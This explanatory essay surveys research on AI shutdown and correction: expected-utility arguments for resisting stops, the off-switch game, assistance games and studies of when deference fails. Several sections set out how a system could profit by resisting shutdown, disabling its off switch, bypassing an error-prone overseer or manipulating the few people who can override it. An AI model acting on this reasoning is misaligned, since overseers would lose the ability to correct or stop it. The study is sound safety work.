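Suppose a system gets a utility of 10 from finishing its task and 0 if it is stopped. It has a 20% chance of being stopped unless it resists, and resisting ensures that it finishes but lowers its utility by 1. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8 if it doesn't resist and 10 − 1 = 9 if it does, so it resists. It would prefer not to resist if resisting lowered its utility by more than 2, which is the chance of being stopped multiplied by the value of finishing. The calculation doesn't include the principal's utility, so the result would be the same even if finishing the task lowered her utility by 50.

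The time horizon matters a great deal. Suppose the system has several such tasks ahead of it, each with a 20% chance that someone permanently stops the system before it finishes the task.

| Tasks ahead | Expected score if it accepts the risk | Score if nobody can stop it | Most it would pay to prevent a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 20 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 35.7 | 100 | 64.3 |

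A system with one short task has much less reason to resist correction than a system with an open-ended one. A robot whose only objective is to deliver one cup of coffee loses nothing by being switched off after the delivery.

The system also needs a way to resist and enough understanding to see that resisting would serve its objective. *You can't get the coffee if you're dead* limits the argument to agents that understand they can't deliver the coffee if they are switched off. An ordinary chess program considers only moves on the board, so however well it plays, it never takes its power cable into account. Giving a system wider access can add ways to resist as well as ways to do its job.

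Finally, the argument requires the system to plan as the first step describes. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments of this kind need an account of what "promoting" a goal means. For the systems that expected-utility theory describes, an action promotes the goal if it raises the expected score. If a system acts from habits learned in training, or has preferences that no single score can represent, the expected-utility calculation may not predict what it will do.

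### The Veto Variable

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, gives the strongest recent statement of the claim. According to Clark, people's power to override a system lowers the expected achievement of its goal by

d = v × L,

where v is the chance that they use the power and L is the expected loss if they do. In the example, v is 0.2, L is 10 and d is 2. The system gains by acting against this power if

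q × Δ > c + p × (d′ − d).

Here q is the chance that the action works, Δ is how much of d it then recovers, and c is the value the system gives up to take it. With probability p, the action also provokes an intervention that would not otherwise have happened, causing a loss of d′. The calculation has the same form whatever the goal is, which is why Clark calls the discount d goal-independent.

The formula also shows how an overseer can reduce the system's reason to resist. Suppose again that the act of resisting lowers the system's utility by 1. If she always notices a failed attempt and responds by stopping the system, resisting is worthwhile only when it works more than 90% of the time. The threshold falls to 50% if she never notices. Clark adds that when no action satisfies the inequality, the system still does worse by its own objective if corrected, but has no worthwhile way to resist.

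Clark concedes that the claim is nearly true by definition once all its conditions are met. The most important condition is that the goal be *settled*, meaning that the system expects no benefit from correction, either as evidence about its goal or as help with its mistakes. This is stricter than having a fixed objective. Suppose the system has a 30% chance of making a mistake that would ruin the task. Its overseer would catch and repair any such mistake, but has a 20% chance of stopping the task for other reasons. Leaving her in place is worth 8, as before, while removing her is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. The system therefore does better with an overseer as long as its error rate is above 10%, even though its objective is fixed.

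That gives Premise 5 some support, but the support is weakest when the objective itself is wrong, which is when the principal needs it. The system benefits when she repairs what its own objective counts as a mistake, but if she steps in because the objective is wrong, she lowers its score on that objective. A more capable system also makes fewer mistakes for her to catch. Clark exempts systems that are uncertain of their objective and treat human decisions as evidence about it, which is the idea behind the off-switch game. However, Clark conjectures, without proof, that settled goals are the usual case, and accepts that this may depend on how developers train a system.

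The most original part of *The Veto Variable* concerns a system whose objective really is human welfare. Such a system has no reason to destroy humanity, but it may have a reason to manipulate the few people who can override it. Clark assumes that about 20,000 people oversee frontier AI, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. If the objective adds up everyone's welfare equally, and manipulation harms only the overseers, then that harm counts for at most about 2.5 millionths of the total, and any larger gain outweighs it.

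This result depends heavily on how the objective counts welfare. If it is bad for people to live under a system that nobody can effectively control, then manipulating the overseers harms all 8.1 billion people, and the small number of overseers no longer matters. The harm to the overseers alone could also be enough to deter a system that adds very little to the world's welfare. Clark does not establish that the gains from manipulation would ever exceed the harm. The argument still shows that getting the objective mostly right is not enough to guarantee Premise 5, because the value people place on staying in control is easy to leave out of the objective.

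Clark also gave the bare premises to eight frontier models and asked what followed. In most of their answers, six of them concluded that the system would have an incentive to reduce interventions. In an earlier pilot, the instructions had said the override was "outside A's control", where A is the system, and three of the eight models inferred no incentive. This was arguably correct, since a system that can do nothing about an override has no reason to try. The experiment shows that current models can follow the argument, but not that they have settled goals themselves.

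### Whether it holds for almost any objective

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that the argument is as general as it sounds. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown, and treats those desires as a random draw from all possible desires. Sia may care about how she reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself, so she might like or dislike resisting shutdown for its own sake. Gallow proves that, for any two options, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. If we know only that Sia can resist or accept shutdown, we should therefore assign a 50% chance that she prefers to resist.

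Gallow also objects to inferring that a system will pursue something because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the risk of failure. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would just delay the milk. He doesn't accept that the drawbacks must be small for a superintelligence either, because what counts as a drawback depends on what it wants. That is a fair warning about systems whose desires are unknown. But if the only drawback of resisting is the time it takes from the task, a more capable system may well need less time.

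Clark replies that the argument does not depend on a random draw. If a goal takes time and the system has to be running to achieve it, stopping the system early makes success less likely, however common such goals are. This is a good answer for the finish-or-resist example, which gives the system a goal of that kind. People also build systems to complete tasks, so the objectives they specify are far from random. But the reply narrows the claim from almost any objective to objectives that need the system to keep running. As Clark acknowledges, it also does not establish how large the incentive is.

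Gallow's results are less comforting when the correction is a change of objective. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and later choose between two prizes, or change her desires in a way that commits her to one of them. She may care whether she changed as well as which prize she gets, so there are three possible outcomes, two of which require keeping her desires. If the value she puts on each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, there is a two-thirds probability that the best one requires keeping her desires. Gallow therefore agrees with Omohundro that there is a bias towards preserving desires, at least in many simple decisions.

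He finds a similar bias towards options that lead to more choices later, but the bias can work against survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and she gets the same choice again each time she survives. Playing leads to more choices, so the bias favours playing.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, go further than Gallow and deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent is instrumentally irrational if it neglects the means to a goal it has, and that an agent that has given up a goal no longer has that goal to neglect. However, an expected-utility maximiser evaluates a change of goal before making it, using its current objective, and the change usually scores badly on that objective. The objection is stronger against the idea that every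 rational agent must plan this way. It also does not affect the argument about shutdown, since a system that is off achieves nothing under either goal.

### From resistance to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks whether the argument supports the claim that it would be hard to build a competent system that accepts shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. He thinks this much stronger conclusion requires substantial further assumptions. The answer matters in practice because some designs that prevent resistance also make a system less useful.

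One missing assumption is that no other goal outweighs the system's reason to resist. A system may value both finishing its task and respecting people's wishes. In the finish-or-resist example, suppose its objective subtracts *w* whenever it resists a stop. Resisting is then worth 9 − *w*, so any *w* above 1 makes the system accept the stop. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly observe that an AI system might value gaining some power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction, just as states seek power without destroying every rival.

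But the weight has to grow with the stakes. With ten tasks ahead and the same loss from resisting, *w* must be above 63.3. Somebody also has to put the term into the objective and give it enough weight, and Premise 1 gives reasons to doubt that this will happen by default. Thorstad is right that the argument needs an assumption about the weights, but anyone who relies on the system to respect a stop also needs one.

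Thorstad also points out that a catastrophe would hinder many goals, so a general interest in self-preservation does not imply that a system would resist shutdown in order to cause one. This point matters less for the case for oversight, which also concerns ordinary losses. For example, the owner of a vending business needs a working off switch even if the worst her system can do is bankrupt her.

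Thorstad says formal versions of the argument have similar gaps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that anyone presses it. He proves that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press. One assumption is that the agent does not care about interfering with the button as such. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes the situation. The request may be a sign that carrying on will have terrible results, and an agent that cares about human preferences will see a difference between obeying and disobeying. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the ground but drops it when told to.

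A system with a fixed objective has only a limited reason to accept correction. If its sole objective is to increase a bank balance, it can treat the owner's request to stop as evidence that continuing would lose money, and it will stop if it predicts a loss. But if she wants it to stop because it is profitably cheating her customers, the request gives it no reason to do so, since its objective gives no weight to following her instructions.

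Thorstad's criticism of a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar is stronger. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any of the reward functions that would have led it to perform perfectly in training. If one of these functions favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping its reward for being off with its reward for another state the agent can keep returning to produces a function that fits the training equally well. The new function favours avoiding shutdown, provided the agent gives enough weight to the future. The more states the agent can keep returning to, the less likely it is to favour shutdown.

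Thorstad objects that real systems generalise from what they have learned. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because its training included no albino snakes. If that is right, the theorem cannot show how often training produces a system that resists correction. The finish-or-resist calculation starts from a given objective, so it does not need the theorem, but it cannot show how often training produces such a system either.

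### What tests of current systems can show

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven current models in *ShutdownMod* and found that the models accepted most requests to shut down, but no model accepted shutdown in every scenario. Such tests can measure how often a system accepts shutdown in a particular setting, and whether changing its training or instructions makes a difference. This is useful to a principal who plans to use the system in a similar setting. Thorstad warns against inferring from these tests what a system would do in a catastrophe, because the tasks involve no significant harm.

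It is harder to tell from these tests whether a system has a fixed objective. A system might refuse a request because it has one, because it doubts that the request is genuine, or because it misunderstands the request. Biyani and colleagues note that a model's explanation does not settle which, because the reasons it gives may not be what caused its behaviour. Acceptance is ambiguous too, because in the finish-or-resist example a system with a fixed objective accepts the stop whenever resisting costs more than 2, just as a system that always accepts would. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

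A more informative test would vary the stakes. If a system accepts a stop when little of its task remains but resists when a lot remains, or changes its behaviour when resisting becomes easier, that is evidence that it is weighing the stop against its objective. If it accepts the stop in every case, that is better evidence for Premise 5, but only for the range of stakes tested.

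## Deference from uncertainty: the off-switch game

A system with a wrong fixed objective has little reason to accept correction. Russell's alternative is a system that is unsure what its principal wants and learns it from her behavior. Such a system might show *deference*, proposing an action and accepting the human's decision. The off-switch game shows when it would do so. Where the model applies, Premise 5 holds without anyone restraining the system, because leaving the off switch alone is the system's own best choice.

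### Assistance games

The off-switch game belongs to a family of models called *assistance games*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the general form. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward at each step. The reward depends on the state of the world, both their actions, and a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward.

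Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers a person's goals from her behavior, but it assumes that she acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, she has a reason to teach the robot her goals. Suppose she makes two items by hand, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, so if she ignored the robot she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples, but not how slightly, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

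Unlike a system with a fixed objective, the robot treats the human's actions as evidence about what its goal should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that the robot has "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human", but they use "fixed objective" in a different sense, since the robot has to learn from the human what that reward is. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the robot is uncertain which utility function the human has but assumes that she has one.

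### Act, switch off, or wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to shutdown. In its model, a system is considering one action, with utility U for a human. She knows U, while the system has only a belief about it. The system moves first. It can act at once, bypassing her, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which has utility 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

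| System's move | Result if she would allow the action | Result if she would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |

These payoffs apply to both the human and the system, because the system aims to maximize her utility. Disabling the switch carries no penalty, so any reason to leave it alone must come from what the system expects her to do.

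Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action with utility U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U) × U], where the average is over the system's belief. The best the system can do without her is to act if the action looks good on average and switch itself off if it doesn't. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

By Theorem 1, Δ is never negative if the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. The proof splits the system's belief into possible gains and possible losses. Let G be the average gain, with losses counted as 0, and let L be the average size of the loss, with gains counted as 0.

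1. Acting at once brings both the gains and the losses, so it is worth G − L.
2. Switching off is worth 0.
3. If the system waits, the human lets the good cases through and stops the bad ones, so waiting is worth G.
4. Waiting therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by G, so Δ is the smaller of G and L.

Neither G nor L can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the system thinks the action could be good or bad, G and L are both positive and waiting is strictly best.

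Russell's example is a system that may book a hotel room for its user. It believes that the booking is worth something between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth the average, 10. If it asks first, there is a 60% chance that she wants the room, which is then worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she says no. Asking is therefore worth

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

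The system does better by asking, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. This equals L, since acting would lose an average of 20 in the 40% of cases that are bad, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

The same formula gives what a free, perfect veto is worth to the principal, and the reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem. Here, though, the system shares her payoff, so the veto's value to her is also the system's reason not to disable it.

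The system may be uncertain about facts rather than her tastes. It might know exactly what she likes in a hotel but not that this one has a building site next door. If she knows, her answer is just as useful. Even a system with a fixed objective can gain from this kind of help, but uncertainty about the objective gives a system another reason to accept correction when the objective is wrong.

Theorem 1 guarantees that the incentive exists, but the incentive can be small. If the system thinks the room is worth between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. With a range from −1 to 99, asking gains only 0.005. The model assumes that asking takes no effort, but a real user has to read the message and reply. If that effort reduces her payoff by 1, a system with either belief books the room without asking. She would want it to do so if its belief is well founded, but a system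 that is mistakenly confident will also skip the question.

### A certain system and a random human

Now suppose the system is certain that the room is worth 10. Booking at once is worth 10, and waiting is worth 10 times the chance that she agrees. If she wrongly refuses one such booking in a hundred, waiting is worth 9.9, so the system bypasses her. A system that is certain the room is worth −10 would switch itself off rather than run even a small risk that she says yes. More generally, Corollary 1 of *The Off-Switch Game* shows that if a system is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human never errs. Even then, waiting is only as good as the best alternative, so any disadvantage to waiting, however small, would make it the worse choice.

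The game represents a fixed objective as a belief about what the human wants, held with probability 1. By Bayes' rule, no evidence can change such a belief, so the system learns nothing about what she wants from her decision. If she presses the switch, it can only conclude that she has made a mistake.

Uncertainty is not enough either. Suppose the system again believes that the room is worth between −40 and 60, but the human presses the switch at random 40% of the time, whether or not she would like the room. Waiting is then worth

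0.6 × 10 = 6,

which is less than the 10 from booking at once. The rational human also says no 40% of the time, and with her, waiting is worth 18. What matters is which bookings she stops, and a random human stops good ones as often as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare her to lightning, which might also cut the power but has nothing to do with whether the action was a good idea.

Waiting for a random decision gives a mixture of the results of acting and switching off, which can't be better than the better of the two. A designer could therefore make a system very uncertain and still fail to get deference if the system models the human as just another part of its environment. To defer, the system has to expect her to be more likely to press the switch when the action is bad.

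### When the human sometimes errs

Real people fall between these extremes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a *noisily rational* human, who chooses the better option more often than the worse one and makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows an action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how error-prone she is. With β at 10, she gets a decision wrong about 27% of the time when the mistake costs 10, but less than 1% of the time when it costs 50. As β approaches 0 she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows her decisions approach a coin toss.

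Theorem 2 gives the incentive to wait when the system's belief about U follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here μ is the mean of the system's belief, and the variance σ² measures its uncertainty. π′ is the slope of π, or how fast the chance that she allows the action rises as the action gets better. E[π′] is the average of this slope over the system's belief, and it roughly measures how well her decisions track what is good for her. C is the event that she corrects the system by overruling its best guess. If μ is positive, the system would have acted, so Pr(C) is the chance that she presses the switch. If μ is negative, Pr(C) is the chance that she lets the action go ahead.

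The second term, |μ|Pr(C), is what the system would expect to lose if her corrections were random, and the first is what it gains because they are not random. The formula follows from a standard identity for normal distributions, E[U × π(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive, subtracting the value of acting, μ, leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the chance that she presses the switch. The derivation for negative μ is similar.

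Some examples show how the terms trade off. They keep the mean of 10 from the hotel example but replace the uniform belief with a normal one.

| System's uncertainty (σ) | Human's error level (β) | σ²E[π′] | \|μ\|Pr(C) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 (rational) | 11.3 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| 30 | 10 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 50 | 4.1 | 4.5 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.8 | −2.3 |

A very uncertain system still defers to a human who makes moderate errors, because she still catches the worst cases. With σ at 30, the system keeps deferring until β reaches about 45. With σ at 5, it bypasses a human it would have deferred to at 30, because it is already fairly sure that the action is good and most of her corrections would be mistakes.

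Hadfield-Menell concludes in *The Off Switch*, a talk on the same results, that the system will keep deferring only if its uncertainty grows with the human's errors. In the third row of the table, raising σ from 30 to 35 would make waiting worthwhile again.

Sometimes a system should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely (σ is low), and the toddler could not tell good driving from bad (β is high). Δ is therefore negative, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But the same calculation leads a system to bypass an adult whom it considers, rightly or wrongly, about as unreliable as a toddler.

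The exact formula depends on the normal distribution and this particular pattern of errors. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, call both assumptions unrealistic and analyze the game with a rational human instead. But the need for uncertainty does not seem to depend on these assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the human's limited rationality differently and also finds that a system will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

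A more serious limitation is that the human's decision is the system's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a system with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself. In the hotel example, if the system could find out exactly what the room is worth to its user by reading her old messages, it could get 18 without asking her. If there were any chance that she would answer wrongly, reading the messages would be better than asking, unless she objected to having her messages read or being bypassed and the system took that into account.

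### How uncertain to make a system

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why trying to guarantee deference by making a system extremely uncertain has a drawback. In their simulation, a designer builds a system for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how preferences vary among customers, and the system gets a noisy signal of what this customer wants. The designer can make the system more uncertain by having it treat the signal as less reliable than it is.

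The customer gets the most value when the system is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. More uncertainty than that strengthens the system's incentive to wait but lowers the value of its actions. The loss is larger with four or eight possible actions than with one, because a system that ignores evidence about the customer can't tell which action to propose, and an off switch is of little use to her if the system keeps proposing the wrong ones.

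The hotel example shows how overconfidence and underconfidence both distort the value a system places on asking. Suppose the evidence supports a range of −40 to 60, but one system believes the range is 5 to 15 and another believes it is −90 to 110. All three ranges have a mean of 10. The overconfident system expects to gain nothing by asking, because it is certain the user wants the room. The underconfident system values asking at about 30, when the evidence supports a value of 18.

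| Cost of asking | Best choice on the evidence | Overconfident system | Underconfident system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask, worth 17 | Books, worth 10 | Asks, worth 17 |
| 12 | Book, worth 10 | Books, worth 10 | Asks, worth 6 |

So when asking a question does little harm compared with making a mistake, it is better for a system to be too uncertain than too confident. This is usually true when an action could do serious harm. It is less often true of the many small decisions that make an assistant useful, and a company that sells an assistant will hear about unnecessary questions more often than about rare disasters. A designer could reasonably want a system to be more cautious about some actions than others, and can do this by representing the possible losses accurately rather than by making the system equally unsure of everything.

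### Building assistants this way

A useful assistant has to make many decisions while it learns about a complicated set of preferences, whereas the off-switch game has only one decision and one unknown number. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 that finding the best pair of strategies for the human and the robot reduces to a planning problem for a single decision maker who can't see everything. The robot doesn't have to remember the whole history, only its current belief about θ. But such planning problems are very hard to solve. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the computation exponentially easier and dropped the requirement that the human be rational, which allowed them to solve larger games. Even so, researchers mostly worked with small grids and a handful of possible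 goals.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved a much larger game, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint. There are more than 10^400 possible blueprints, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

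PPO, a standard method of training by trial and error, did badly. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself, which helped slightly. They warn that this could be dangerous because, unlike the shared reward, it might give the assistant an incentive to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

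AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. The assistant then uses these predictions to search possible sequences of moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go. To train it, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a realistic simulated human, so they recorded five people building houses and trained a model to imitate them. They combined this model with planning so that the simulated human built at about the same speed as real people.

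They compared the result with two assistants modeled on common ways of training AI. One predicted what the human would do next, as code-completion tools do. The other started from the same predictions and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | Share of the house the assistant built | Actions by the simulated human |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the human | 2.3% | 240 |
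| Imitates an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots to give answers that people prefer, because that method is hard to apply to this game.

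The most relevant result for deference is how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others itself. Nobody had programmed this response; it came from treating her action as evidence about the goal, as the theory predicts. However, the experiment did not test whether the assistant would preserve her ability to correct it or switch it off, because there was no off switch and the assistant had no way to block her corrections.

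*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to language models. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and estimate how likely each is. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and asks only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden of asking. This is close to the hotel calculation, with a language model supplying the probabilities and utilities.

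They tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than a system that always asked.

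Another test used ambiguous questions and let some users correct an answer after receiving it. With these users, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total (its questions plus the users' corrections), while every other method needed more. REVOIR accounts for the fact that acting first and accepting a correction afterwards can take less effort than asking, which is sensible when a mistake is easy to undo.

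General reasoning ability did not produce the same behavior. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, reason for longer without their method, it asked for very few clarifications. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the question. This is some evidence that designers have to deliberately build in this kind of deference. But language models played the users in these tests, and REVOIR relied on a language model's estimate of what each user would value. That estimate is a proxy for the user's true utility and can be wrong.

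In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who play many rounds, during which the human's preferences may change. They give learning methods for both players that, over a long run, earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held belief about the difficulty of certain computing problems is false. This limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant may do much better on ordinary tasks. But their assistant sees the shared reward after every round, whereas a real system can't directly observe how good an outcome was for its principal.

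*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a building-block example to show that an assistant that infers goals can also be impossible to correct. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes, and each has one block left to place. The first shape needs both blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants the first shape, but the robot starts out 80% sure that she wants the second.

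If she puts her block at the side, the robot reasons that somebody who wanted the second shape would also have put it there half the time. Its belief in the first shape rises only from 20% to 33%, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she puts her block on top, the robot puts its block at the side, which again gives the wrong shape. Neither placement of her remaining block gets her the shape she wants, even though the robot shares her reward, is uncertain about her goal and treats her actions as evidence.

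The robot wrongly assumes that the human acts as if she were alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that expects her to choose her move with its response in mind. This robot takes a block at the side as a signal for the first shape and a block on top as a signal for the second, so she can get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. They prove that this works when every goal has its own signal and giving the signal leaves the human no worse off. The proof also assumes that she always picks the right signal, so it does not cover misleading signals.

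## Deference when humans err or know less

The robot in the building-block example failed because its model of how the human chose her moves was wrong. Deference can also fail when the system models her choices accurately, if her answer does not reliably reflect what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the system's reason to wait for her answer to Good's theorem, under which free information never lowers the expected utility of someone about to choose. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the theorem is not enough to justify deference and may not apply to real AI systems.

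### How many wrong answers deference can survive

Neth returns to the hotel booking, with a system that believes the room is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. There is a 90% chance that she wants the room, with an average value of 45, and a 10% chance that she does not, with an average value of −5. As before, booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answers are always right.

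Now suppose that the system gets a wrong answer with probability ε: a no when she wants the room, or a yes when she does not. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This drops below 40 once ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. A system that expects wrong answers more often than that does better by booking the room without asking.

The threshold depends on the system's prior beliefs. If acting has a positive expected value, asking is better than acting as long as ε is below L/(G + L), where G and L are the average gain and loss defined earlier (here 40.5 and 0.5).

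| Values the system considers possible | Booking at once | Asking, if answers are always right | Highest error rate at which it still asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

Neth can therefore construct a failure for any error rate above zero by making the system more confident, even when the stakes are high. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. Suppose the system estimates that the plan is almost certainly worth 100, with a one-in-a-million chance that people would hate the new sky so much that the plan would be worth −10,000. L is then 0.01, so the system will consult people only if it expects fewer than about one wrong answer in 10,000.

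Whether 1.2% is a realistic error rate depends on the kind of error. The system might mishear the user, or she might lie, deceive herself or mislead it for strategic reasons. Mishearing is fairly easy to fix. A system that mishears 5% of answers could ask three times and take the majority answer, which would reduce the error rate to 0.7% if the mishearings were independent. Repeating the question does not help if the user is deceiving herself. Designers could try to make the system ignore the possibility of misleading answers, but Neth expects such a system to do badly at tasks that require understanding people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

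Neth's example also assumes that errors are equally common whatever the stakes. A noisily rational user makes most of her mistakes in close calls, where they do the least harm. With such a user and the same range of −10 to 90, the system stops asking only if her error rate reaches nearly 8% of bookings. Mistakes concentrated in close calls therefore undermine deference less than mistakes that are equally likely at any stakes.

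The direction of the errors matters too, because the system has more reason to bypass an overcautious overseer than a careless one. Wängberg and colleagues show that the system's best choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. Acting is better than asking when the gains the human would wrongly veto outweigh the losses she would rightly veto. The formula in their theorem has a misprint, but the proof gives this rule. In the hotel case, a user who refuses 2% of good bookings gives the system a reason to bypass her. The system has no such reason if the user approves every booking, because asking her has the same result as booking at once, even though she provides no protection.

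Wängberg and colleagues model a human who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* calls this counterintuitive, but it does no harm when there are only two options, because a person who errs and a person with the opposite preferences would both choose the worse one. With more options, the model would be too pessimistic, because people who make a mistake seldom pick the worst option.

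### Hearing an answer and being bound by it

If 2% of answers are wrong, asking is worth about 39.7, less than the 40 from booking at once. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, even though the question is free, because the theorem applies to someone who can still choose after hearing the answer. According to Neth, a system that defers gets information but also gives up an option, since it can no longer hear a no and book the room anyway.

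A system that remained free to ignore the user's answer would neither gain nor lose by asking, because it would book the room whatever she said. After a no, there is an 84% chance that she does not want the room. However, an unwanted booking loses only 5 on average, while a wanted one gains 45, so booking still has an expected value of about +2.8.

Good's theorem therefore gives the system a reason to listen to her but not to obey her. Premise 5 requires obedience, because an owner cannot correct a system that reads her objections and carries on. The distinction does not matter in the original off-switch game with a rational human, because a system that fully trusts her answer will choose to follow it.

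### When a system would rather not know

Even an AI system's reason to listen to humans depends on how it makes decisions. Good's theorem requires that the system maximize expected utility and be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and Neth doubts that every AI system will meet these conditions.

Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes, which the philosopher Lara Buchak argues is closer to how many people actually choose. In a simple version, an option's score is its worst outcome plus each possible improvement on it, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −10, and the human's answer is right 80% of the time. Acting at once scores

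−10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2.

If the system asked and heard a no, it would be only 69% sure that the action was good. Acting would then score −0.4, so it would stop. Asking therefore leads to +10 with a probability of 72%, to 0 with a probability of 26% and to −10 with a probability of 2%, which scores

−10 + 0.98² × 10 + 0.72² × 10 = 4.8.

The risk-sensitive system acts without asking because it might get a misleading "no" and obey it. An expected-utility maximizer would lose nothing by asking, since it would act after either answer. Designers could avoid risk-sensitive systems for this reason, but Neth points out that many people are risk-sensitive and may want their AI systems to be as well.

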